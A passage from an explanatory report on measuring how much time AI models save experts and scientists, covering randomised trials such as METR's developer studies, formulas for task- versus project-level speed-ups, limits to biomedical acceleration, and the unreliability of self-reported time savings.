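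The five people in Nadgir and colleagues' trial also wrote the paper. This makes sense for a small team, because authors need no recruiting, understand the protocol and have a reason to follow it carefully. However, they also know what the study is meant to find. They might unintentionally persist longer when an agent struggles, or work less urgently without one. If their solo work took 10% longer as a result, a true speed-up of 1.5 would appear as 1.65.

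Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Nobody reproduced a paper they had already examined while choosing tasks, and the team published detailed terminal logs of the sessions. Readers can check these logs for long pauses or abandoned approaches, but can't tell from them how hard someone was trying.

More tasks don't help either, because a confidence interval reflects random variation, not a bias that affects every session. A better check is to have outsiders do the same tasks and compare the results. Outsiders also have expectations about AI, but they have less at stake in the answer. They would also make the sample more varied, since all five authors had a master's degree in data science and experience with this kind of work.

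### Getting more from few experts

When experts are scarce, pairing is usually the best first step, unless the tasks are hard to match or carry-over effects are likely. Giving each expert more tasks also helps at first, especially when times vary a lot from task to task, but the gains soon level off. A team that can pay for 100 more tasks will usually learn more by spreading them over new experts.

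A single laboratory may not have enough people, which is why several of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted shared task libraries and common rules for control conditions. Suppose ten laboratories follow the same protocol, each with five experts who do ten tasks. If one laboratory found a speed-up of 1.5, its 95% interval would be about 0.9 to 2.6. An average of 1.5 across all ten would have an interval of about 1.2 to 1.8, even if the true speed-up varied somewhat between laboratories.

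A *pooled analysis* combines the results of separate trials in this way. It works best with the original times, because researchers can then handle unfinished and incorrect work the same way in every trial. It can't correct for a biased selection of trials. If only twelve-pair trials with significant results are published, pooling a hundred of them would give a very precise estimate of 1.77 for a speed-up that is really 1.5. It also doesn't make sense to average trials of a 2024 chatbot and a 2026 agent and present the result as the effect of "AI".

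Some researchers would rather stop using significance tests. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten people with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time.

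They conclude that such studies should record in detail what happens at each stage and let everyone attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Users of o1 said its long answers slowed them down. This kind of detail can explain why a model saves or wastes time, but measuring how many hours it saves still requires a larger sample.

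Whatever the study design, researchers should report an interval with the speed-up multiplier. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests stating in one sentence who did which tasks, what access they had, what the comparison was, and how large the effect was, with its confidence interval. If twelve pairs gave a speed-up of 1.3, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 2. The data would fit anything from tasks taking about a fifth longer with the model to the model halving the time, so it would be misleading to headline the result either as experts working 30% faster or as the model making no difference.

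## How does the choice of tasks change the answer?

Recruiting more experts makes a result more precise, but only for the kinds of tasks they did. A model that halves the time a chemist spends writing code may save her no time when she purifies a compound. A trial with mostly coding tasks would therefore show a larger saving than one with mostly purification tasks, even with the same chemist and the same model.

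### Who picks the tasks, and when

Researchers can write the tasks themselves and give everyone the same ones. Several people then do each task, which makes it easier to tell a fast expert from an easy task. But tasks that work well in a trial are usually short and self-contained, with checkable answers, and models tend to do well on such tasks. The researchers have also done some of the work in advance. A biologist in a trial might get a clean data set and a precise question, while in her own laboratory she might first spend a week deciding what to ask and discovering that samples were mislabelled. The trial can't measure whether the model would have shortened that week.

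If experts bring their own tasks, as in METR's trials with developers, they do real work, and the kinds of work they do most often appear most often in the trial. But they can withhold some tasks.

The answer also depends on when somebody writes the list of tasks. A list written after the model became available can include Cadillac tasks, so it tends to show a larger speed-up than one written earlier.

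Researchers could sample tasks from a plan the experts wrote before they had the model, such as a grant application, although such plans go out of date. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI. He also suggests adding a small delay to every task, such as a minute of CAPTCHAs. People would probably stop doing the tasks that were hardly worth their time.

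Some tasks have no work-alone baseline to measure. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports a task review in which participants said whether they could have completed their own part of a task without AI, with the same scope and quality. They rated 151 tasks (33.2%) as infeasible without it, all from 27 of the 56 participants. These ratings are opinions about work that participants did not attempt without AI. If the ratings are right, a trial would have to exclude such tasks or let the solo attempts run to the time cap.

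### METR's follow-up trial

METR ran into these problems when it repeated its developer trial with newer tools, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial began in August 2025 and produced data from 57 open-source developers, with a median of ten years' experience, on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. As before, the developers chose and described each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

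| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Taken at face value, the follow-up suggests a modest saving, though both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some tasks and developers were missing from it. In its survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI.

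A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut eight of them to nine hours and the other two to two hours, saving 24% of the time across all ten. If she withholds those two from the trial, it finds a saving of only 10%.

Lower pay probably made this worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial but only $50 in the follow-up. A developer who values her time at $100 an hour would find a slow manual task worth doing at the old rate but not at the new one. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason people held back, but it can't separate the two effects because the pay and the tools changed at the same time.

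METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound on the true effect, because the missing people and tasks were those for which developers expected AI to help most. Some developers also didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, which probably removed some of the slowest manual work from the data.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell where AI will help them. In METR's first trial, developers expected AI to save them time, but they took longer with it. If their expectations were no better than guesses, the withheld tasks would be much like the others, and leaving them out would hardly change the result. Researchers could test this by asking developers to forecast how long each submitted task would take with and without AI, then checking whether the tasks with the largest forecast savings also had the largest measured savings.

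Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different types of tasks that suited agents, so the measured saving could be larger than the saving on the work they used to do. The lower bound therefore applies to the developers' work in late 2025 and is weaker evidence about their work before AI.

### Why trials with scientists face the same problem

METR's evidence comes from software developers, but the same problem could arise in other fields. A biologist who can analyse a set of images in an afternoon with an agent has little reason to spend two weeks doing it by hand, especially before a grant deadline. Trials of scientists also have fewer people to recruit from. If only 30 people have mastered a technique and the ten keenest users of AI refuse to take part, the researchers can't easily replace them.

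The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that new baselines are hard to collect because people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. It proposes using old records of how long tasks took people, and expressing a model's contribution as the hours an unassisted engineer would have needed in 2022. Few scientific tasks are likely to have such records, because laboratories rarely time their work precisely.

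METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It has also considered giving everyone a fixed task. This prevents people from withholding tasks of their own, but they can still decline to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its earlier model Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up and a time saving of 45%.

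Because this design replaces the work-alone baseline with the older model, it doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with no AI. Researchers could work that out only if they also knew how long people needed for the same task without AI.

Fewer experts might refuse to take part if the trial compares the model with a human collaborator, because those who don't get the model would spend the week with a skilled colleague rather than alone. But experts who expect the model to be far better than a colleague would still be reluctant, so the trial would again lose the people likely to gain most.

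### Which features of a task matter

Very short tasks leave a model little time to save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) timed about 1,000 US adults who did tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, and compared the times with other people's predictions. It found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Participants with the model had to send it at least one prompt, so they couldn't skip it when it didn't help.

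One reason a model may not help on a short task is that using it has a fixed cost, which matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose that instructing the model and checking its answer take an expert 20 minutes, and that the model cuts the rest of the work to a third. Then

T₁ = 20 minutes + T₀/3

A half-hour task still takes half an hour, while a ten-hour task takes three hours and 40 minutes, a saving of 63%. In practice, the saving doesn't keep growing like this, because longer tasks also take longer to check and give the model more chances to make mistakes.

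Familiarity with the work tends to reduce the time saved, for the same reason that experts often save less than novices. This may partly explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where developers worked on projects they knew well. The follow-up doesn't help settle this. The new developers, some of whom worked on less mature projects, saved less time than the returning ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

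Experts also have *tacit knowledge*, which they gained from experience and never wrote down. A biologist may know that one antibody often fails or that a certain instrument drifts in hot weather. On her own project, she has to explain this to the model or correct its mistakes afterwards. A task written for a trial usually contains everything needed to solve it, so she doesn't have to spend that time. Such a task also removes an advantage that a colleague from her laboratory would normally have over the model, because the colleague already knows these things.

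How easily the expert can check the work also matters. She can run a program to test whether it is faster, but might need days to judge a research plan. Model developers also find it easier to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models for METR on a set of tasks, some of which required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A fixed task with an automatic score would not reveal these weaknesses.

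Physical steps also limit how much time a model can save. A model can help a biologist plan an experiment in minutes, but the cells still need days to grow. The time saved looks large if the trial covers only the planning, but may be barely noticeable if it covers the whole experiment.

The model's training data may include a solution to the task. Published problems are convenient because the researchers already know the answer, but a model that reproduces the answer from its training data will save time that it couldn't save on new research. An original task can also become unreliable once its solution is public, because later models may train on it, so *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends old timed tasks only if they are not in the training data. A laboratory can reduce the risk by using its own unpublished data and keeping the solutions private.

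### From a task to a project

A large saving on one task can be a small saving on the project it belongs to. Suppose a project takes T hours, and a model speeds up a share s of that work by a factor of β. The affected work took sT hours and now takes sT/β, while everything else still takes (1 − s)T. The speed-up of the whole project therefore follows the formula that Cunningham gives for a working day:

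T / ((1 − s)T + sT/β) = 1/((1 − s) + s/β)

If a model triples the speed of tasks that take up 40% of a project's hours, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.4/3) = 1.36. A 100-hour project then takes about 73 hours. The model saves 67% of the time on those tasks, but only 27% overall.

Even if the model did its 40 hours of work instantly, the remaining 60 hours would limit the project's speed-up to 1.67. The project would gain just as much if the model were only three times as fast but could do 60 of the hours instead of 40. Once a model is fast, finding more tasks for it usually helps more than making it faster.

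As with the working day, s has to be the share from before the expert had the model. The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. This makes sense for a single project, because extra code can't replace a missing experiment. Over several years, however, a scientist can choose projects that involve more of the fast work. Cunningham allows for this with an *elasticity of substitution*, ε, which measures how well more of the fast work can stand in for the slow work:

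gain in output = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

For the example with s = 0.4 and β = 3, the gain depends heavily on ε:

| ε | Meaning | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | Fast work can replace a little of the slow work | 1.45 |
| 1 | The scientist divides her time as before | 1.55 |
| 2 | She moves much of her time to the fast work | 1.80 |
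| Unlimited | Fast work can replace all of the slow work | 3.00 |

(At ε = 1, the formula is replaced by its limit, β^s.) METR used this approach in July 2026 for researchers who divide their time between coding and other work. It tried a range of values because it did not know which value applied to AI research.

The work that the model doesn't speed up can also grow. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. Colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and asked for revisions more often. If the other 60 hours in the example grew by a tenth, the project's speed-up would fall from 1.36 to 1.26. Scientists who report a growing backlog of untested ideas may be describing a similar bottleneck.

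The savings above are in working hours, which can differ from savings in elapsed time when tasks overlap. If a scientist spends two months writing analysis code while her mice age for six months, a model that halves the coding time saves her a month of work, but she doesn't get the result any sooner.

### How much faster could biomedical research become?

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole research projects. It divides the time that AI could shorten by an acceleration factor, then adds the time that biological processes take regardless, such as the months a tumour needs to grow.

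Their main example is an invented 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading and data analysis, and 12 months of physical work in the laboratory, three of which can't be shortened. The table gives the project's length in months. The physical speed-ups depend on robots as well as models.

| | Physical work as before | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
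|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as before | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If AI doubles the speed of the cognitive work alone, the whole project runs 1.5 times as fast. If AI makes that work 100 times faster, the project still runs only about 3 times as fast, because the laboratory work still takes a year. In the most extreme case, the project runs 10 times as fast, and the three fixed months make up 83% of the remaining time.

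These factors are scenarios rather than measurements. Hebenstreit and colleagues drew them from 20 estimates in 16 publications. Most of the estimates were either below 3 or very large, and they chose 2 for existing systems and 100 and 25 for future ones. Their literature search ended in March 2025, so even the lower factor is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The largest estimates come from the comparisons least like a timed trial. One agent took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples, while two bioinformatics facilities reported 10 to 12 hours for that type of task. The study reports this as a 120- to 140-fold speed-up, but nobody timed experts with and without the agent on the same data. If a biologist spent an hour checking the agent's answer, the speed-up would fall to about tenfold.

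The speed-up for a task and for a whole project can also differ widely within one organisation. A company that runs automated laboratories for other scientists says it can produce data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. But it estimates the time to publication at one year instead of 1.96 years, which is only about twice as fast. By the project formula, both figures can be right if producing data used to take about half of the project's time.

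Hebenstreit and colleagues compared the invented project with real ones by asking eight biomedical researchers about projects they had led and published in prominent journals. The real projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the invented project. About 52 of those months, or 73%, went to tasks the study classes as cognitive. Doubling the speed of those tasks would cut the total from 72 months to 46, a 1.57-fold speed-up.

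That is probably too optimistic, because the cognitive category includes ethics approval and publication, which are mostly waiting. In one study the paper cites, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on each round. Suppose 12 of the 52 months in the cognitive category were waiting that a model couldn't shorten. Doubling the speed of the other 40 would bring the whole project down to 52 months, a speed-up of 1.38. If the model made those 40 months of work a hundred times faster, the 12 months of waiting would reduce the project's speed-up from 3.5 to 2.2.

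The eight researchers also doubted other parts of the estimate. All seven who rated experiment design thought a hundredfold acceleration was too high, as did seven of eight for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight thought a 25-fold acceleration was too high for carrying out experiments. They found large gains more believable for ethics approval and writing papers, but even there only about half called the estimates plausible. The sample is small and unusual, since all eight had published in leading journals, and their projects may have been longer than most. But some of the limits they named hold regardless of anyone's opinion of AI. One had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to wait three months after a treatment to measure its effect.

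## How far can experts' own estimates of time saved be trusted?

When experts won't work without a model, or a trial would cost too much, researchers can still ask them a *counterfactual question*, such as how long last week's work would have taken without AI. To estimate the time saved, experts have to compare the time they spent with a time they can only imagine. A chemist who finishes a calculation in three hours may remember that time perfectly and still not know whether she would have needed four hours or ten without the model.

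METR's early-2025 trial is the main case in which researchers asked experts for such estimates and also measured the effect on the same tasks.

### What the developers believed

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and tried to split large ones into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. Simulated coin flips then allowed AI on 136 tasks and ruled it out on 110. After the study, each developer gave one overall estimate of how much AI had changed their completion times.

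Becker and colleagues also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them according to how well they predicted the result.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | New time for a ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 6.1 hours |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 6.2 hours |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 7.6 hours |
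| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 8.0 hours |
| Measured result | +19% | 11.9 hours |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time. Its lower end is close to zero, so the evidence that AI slowed the developers down is fairly weak. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is much stronger, because even 2% more time is far from the 20% saving they thought they had made. When METR (2025) announced the trial, it considered emphasising only this gap, rather than whether AI had sped the developers up or slowed them down.

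The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts correlated well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without), and the times they reported after each task implied almost the same slowdown as their screen recordings. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since the slowdown shrank as the forecast saving grew and disappeared on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least a third. This gives some support to METR's argument that developers in its later trial withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

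The developers in METR's study were wrong about the overall effect, and working with the tools for weeks barely changed their minds. One reason may be that each developer did only about 15 tasks, all different. If a bug takes three hours to fix with AI, the developer can't tell whether the tool added an hour or the bug was just hard. METR could detect the slowdown because it compared average times across all 246 tasks.

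### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of tasks. The projects were large and old, which made them hard for the models to work in. The tools were unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as that one odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work.

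The fifth explanation is that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. They could stop using AI whenever they liked, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have worked without it. They kept using it because they believed it was helping.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including outdated models and unfamiliar software. For example, developers who used similar code editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI. The evidence on the other ten explanations was mixed or missing. Many of these checks compare small groups, and the researchers warn against relying on any single one.

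The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for testing up-to-date tools when many studies still relied on older models. But several weaknesses remain:

- *Practice with the tools.* Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to save about 25% of the time. After publication, a second developer corrected his earlier answer and said he had used it for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brought the estimated saving for experienced users to about zero.
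- *Order of work.* Developers chose which task to do next. If they did the AI-free tasks when they were fresh, the tools would look worse than they were, though no one reported doing this.
- *Behaviour in a study.* Some developers said the experiment led them to use AI more than was sensible.
- *Pay.* METR paid by the hour, which gave no reward for finishing quickly. It avoided bonuses for finished tasks because these might have encouraged careless work or splitting tasks into smaller pieces.

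The result is now mainly of historical interest. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools pointed to a saving of about 18% for the developers who returned. Their earlier estimate of 20% would have been nearly right by then. The original trial shows that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how far people misjudge newer tools.

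### Where the error may come from

The trial directly supports one part of the explanation. The developers reported the length of each task accurately, so their mistake must have come from comparing the time they took with AI to the time they would have needed without it. It is less clear why they got this comparison wrong.

People's idea of how long work takes by hand may change once they get used to AI. System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) had begun to judge even their manual work by the speed they reached with AI. One described a task that took a full day by hand and 15 to 30 minutes with AI. Someone used to the faster pace may find manual work painfully slow and overestimate how long it would take. But the interviews can't show whether the administrators' estimates were wrong.

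#### Less effort felt as less time

Suppose a biologist writes a program by hand in two hours of hard concentration. With a model she needs two and a half hours, but spends much of it reading suggestions and drinking coffee. She may well remember the session with the model as shorter.

Some evidence fits this idea. One developer in METR's trial said working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it besides speed. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded students' brain activity and eye movements while they programmed. Two signals suggested the students were less mentally engaged when they had AI, although heart-rate variability and skin conductance did not differ.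 The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which the coding assistant Copilot did not make people faster or more successful, but 79% preferred working with it.

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), programmers without AI reported more time pressure, effort and frustration than those with it. However, they completed less work within the 25-minute limit, so they had good reason to feel rushed. Only 14 people worked without AI, compared with 62 who had it.

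Other results suggest that people can like a tool without believing it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. None of these studies tests whether lower effort causes people to overestimate time savings. The developers in METR's study rated the effort each task took. A future trial could collect the same ratings along with an estimate of the time saved on each task, then check whether the estimates were least accurate for the tasks that felt easiest.

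#### Forgotten checking and waiting

Experts may remember how quickly a model wrote the code and forget how long they spent checking it. In METR's recordings, developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. If a task that would take ten hours without AI took 11.9 hours with it, a developer who forgot all of that reviewing, cleanup and waiting would remember about 10.4 hours. That would still not lead them to believe that AI had cut the time to eight hours. Forgetting these activities can therefore explain only part of the error, unless the developers also overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI.

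Overlooking the time spent checking AI output could distort experts' estimates more where checking takes longer. Burelli and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent up to 34% of their sessions double-checking and editing AI-written code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice, and they reported spending less time on every activity except reviewing. People evidently notice some of the extra checking when a survey asks about each activity separately.

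Experts can't easily notice work that falls on somebody else. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' output had grown, but code review time and the number of bugs and incidents had grown several times faster. A developer could truthfully report saving five hours while colleagues spent six more hours reviewing and repairing the code.

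#### Extra tasks counted as savings

This can't explain much of the error in METR's trial, because developers listed their tasks before they knew which ones would allow AI. But it can matter a lot in a survey.

A few hours of extra work with AI could greatly raise an expert's estimate of the speed-up, even if that work has little value. In an example from METR, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic would honestly report a speed-up of 3.9, even if the website added almost nothing to the value of the week's work. For the same reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats its own estimates of how long engineers' code would have taken by hand as an upper limit on the time saved.

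### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. One question asked about speed, and three others asked in different ways about the value of their work:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them
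- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answer to the speed question was 3 times. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

METR expected speed to exceed value because of extra tasks like the website, but it did not expect answers to the value questions to differ so much. It had designed two of these questions to give roughly equivalent answers, since someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's value should also say that they would have produced half of it without AI. The answers still differed meaningfully. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because people working together lose time coordinating, but the answers did not clearly show this.

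The wording of the question can therefore change the result from a 40% gain in value to a doubling, even when the same people answer about the same month of work. The answers to the different questions were correlated, so respondents were not picking numbers at random, but a person with an exaggerated view of AI could also give consistent answers.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. They might also do work where AI helps less, or have fewer opportunities to switch to work where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't show which explanation is right because nobody measured the staff's actual gains.

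#### Checking the extreme answers

METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work that two of them had done with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match what it thought agents could do. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

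This check is useful, but METR didn't apply it to the people who reported no gain, some of whom may have underestimated what AI did for them. METR also removed ten of the original 359 respondents because they gave many inconsistent or impossible answers. Only about a third of respondents gave no such answers. The most common problem was a division of working time that could not be right.

The sample is another source of uncertainty because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey.

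#### Why there is no simple correction

It is tempting to adjust these answers by the error in METR's 2025 trial. But a respondent who reports a speed-up of 3 believes that AI saves her 67% of the time, and there are at least two ways to make the correction:

- *Subtract the same number of points.* The developers were wrong by 39 percentage points, which would leave a saving of 28%, or a speed-up of 1.4.
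- *Correct by the same proportion.* The developers' measured time was about 1.5 times what they believed it to be (1.19/0.8). This would leave a saving of 50%, or a speed-up of 2.

The trial doesn't show which correction is right, or whether either applies to people using newer tools for different work. METR notes that surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments. But most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

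Respondents thought the value of their work in March 2025 had been 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. This is close to the 1.25-times speed-up developers in the trial believed they had achieved at about that time. The agreement suggests that people's impressions have been fairly stable, but the trial shows that many people can make the same mistake.

### Asking people to guess the other condition

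A trial that randomly assigns experts to work with or without a model can test their estimates by asking each of them how long the task would have taken in the other condition. Suppose people with the model take 60 minutes on average and guess that they would have needed 150 without it, while people without the model take 90 minutes and guess that they would have needed 40 with it. Because assignment was random, each group's measured time is a fair check on the other group's guess. The true saving is 33%, but the first group's guess implies 60% and the second group's 56%. Since people who worked without the model also overestimate its benefit, the experience of using it can't be the only cause of the error.

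In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 participants, all new to biology, work either with 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or with only ordinary internet resources. The paper charts the measured times beside the participants' guesses for the other condition, but gives no average error.

The comparison also has weaknesses that would affect any such calculation. Ten participants alternated between conditions, while the other 47 typically did a single task. Those who alternated could draw on recent experience of both conditions, which most people answering a survey can't do. On most question sets, only two people attempted each question. Participants could also stop when they were no longer making progress, so a short time could mean they solved the problem quickly or gave up early.

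Participants also judged poorly whether they had finished. Those who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average with models and about 35% without. A scientist who accepts a wrong answer after an hour may report that the model saved her three hours. Even if she remembers the time she spent perfectly, her estimate leaves out the time she still needs to find and fix the mistake.

### Making self-reports more useful

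Self-reports are worth collecting despite these problems. A survey can cover hundreds of people in many fields for less than the cost of a small trial. It can include long projects, and people who would refuse to give up AI for even a week. It can also record that a scientist took on analyses she would never have attempted before, which timing individual tasks would miss. Self-reports may be better for comparing time saved between tasks than for estimating the overall saving, since METR's developers had some idea of where AI would help most.

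Experts' estimates of time saved can be ambiguous unless the question is worded carefully. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests asking staff what percentage speed-up they experience on each type of task. An answer of "50%" could mean that tasks take half as long, which saves 50% of the time, or that the person works one and a half times as fast, which saves 33%. The paper also suggests asking how many hours a week AI saves. If someone who works 40 hours says ten, it is unclear whether the same work would have taken 50 hours without AI or whether she is counting ten hours of extra tasks.

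*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) avoided some of this ambiguity by asking how long a task that traditionally takes one workday would take with AI. About 95% of respondents reported a gain, and 26% said the task would take six hours. The question fixes the baseline but lets people imagine any task, and many may think of one that suits AI. The paper also warns that respondents may be optimistic or give the answer they think others approve of.

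A better set of questions would start with a specific piece of work, such as the last data analysis the scientist finished. It would then ask:

1. How many hours did you spend on it, including instructions, waiting and checking?
2. How many hours would the same analysis have taken without AI?
3. Would you have done it at all without AI?
4. How many hours did colleagues spend checking or correcting it?

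Choosing the most recent analysis makes it harder to pick one because it succeeded. Researchers can use the third question to identify extra tasks and report them separately.

*Time diaries*, in which people record their activities during the day, can make the answer to the first question more accurate, especially when people switch to other work while an agent runs. METR plans to explore such time-use studies alongside better questionnaires. But a diary of AI-assisted work doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI, which is the part the developers in METR's study got wrong.

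METR also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity within a company. A manager can compare several people's output and may have less of a stake in the tool. But nobody has shown that managers judge more accurately, and the outside experts who predicted the result of METR's trial were further off than the developers. Managers may also miss unpaid overtime or judge productivity by how much code or text their staff produce.

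Another approach is to have a model estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this with 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff from January 2026. Comparing the model's estimates with the time the staff had spent gave speed-ups of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The method avoids bias from respondents who want to look productive, but the time needed by hand is still a guess, because nobody did the work that way.

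The most convincing way to check experts' estimates is to time a random sample of their tasks. Suppose 200 scientists each forecast how long their next five tasks will take with and without a model. Researchers choose 60 of these tasks at random, flip a coin to decide which ones allow the model, and time them. If the scientists forecast that those tasks would take 50% as long with the model, but they actually take 70% as long, the forecast ratio was too low by a factor of 1.4. Researchers could then multiply the ratios forecast for the other tasks by 1.4, so a task forecast to fall from ten hours to four would be expected to take 5.6. The correction would be imprecise with only 60 tasks, and it wouldn't cover work that people refuse to do without AI.

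Few studies have checked experts' estimates of time saved against measured times. When METR reported its 2026 survey, it knew of only one study, its own trial of early-2025 tools, that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. A check would also need a new timed sample when the models change, because expected and real savings may grow at different rates.

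## What do surveys and usage records say about scientists' time?

Surveys reach far more scientists than timed trials do, and an AI company can also study records of what its users ask its models. Three companies published such studies in the autumn of 2026. Google and Google DeepMind worked with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI published *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), and Anthropic published *How scientists use Claude* (2026). All three offer AI models to scientists, so they have an interest in the results.

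| Study | Usage records | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues (Google) | About 15 million interactions with Gemini, from which software picked out scientific work | 637 scientists |
| Liao and colleagues (OpenAI) | 580,186 scientific messages from 1,819 scientists, August–September 2026 | 251 scientists |
| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions on personal accounts, August–September 2026 | 528 researchers |

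### How much time scientists think they save

The US and UK scientists in the Google survey reported that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used AI every day. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that this share may be higher than among scientists in general, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

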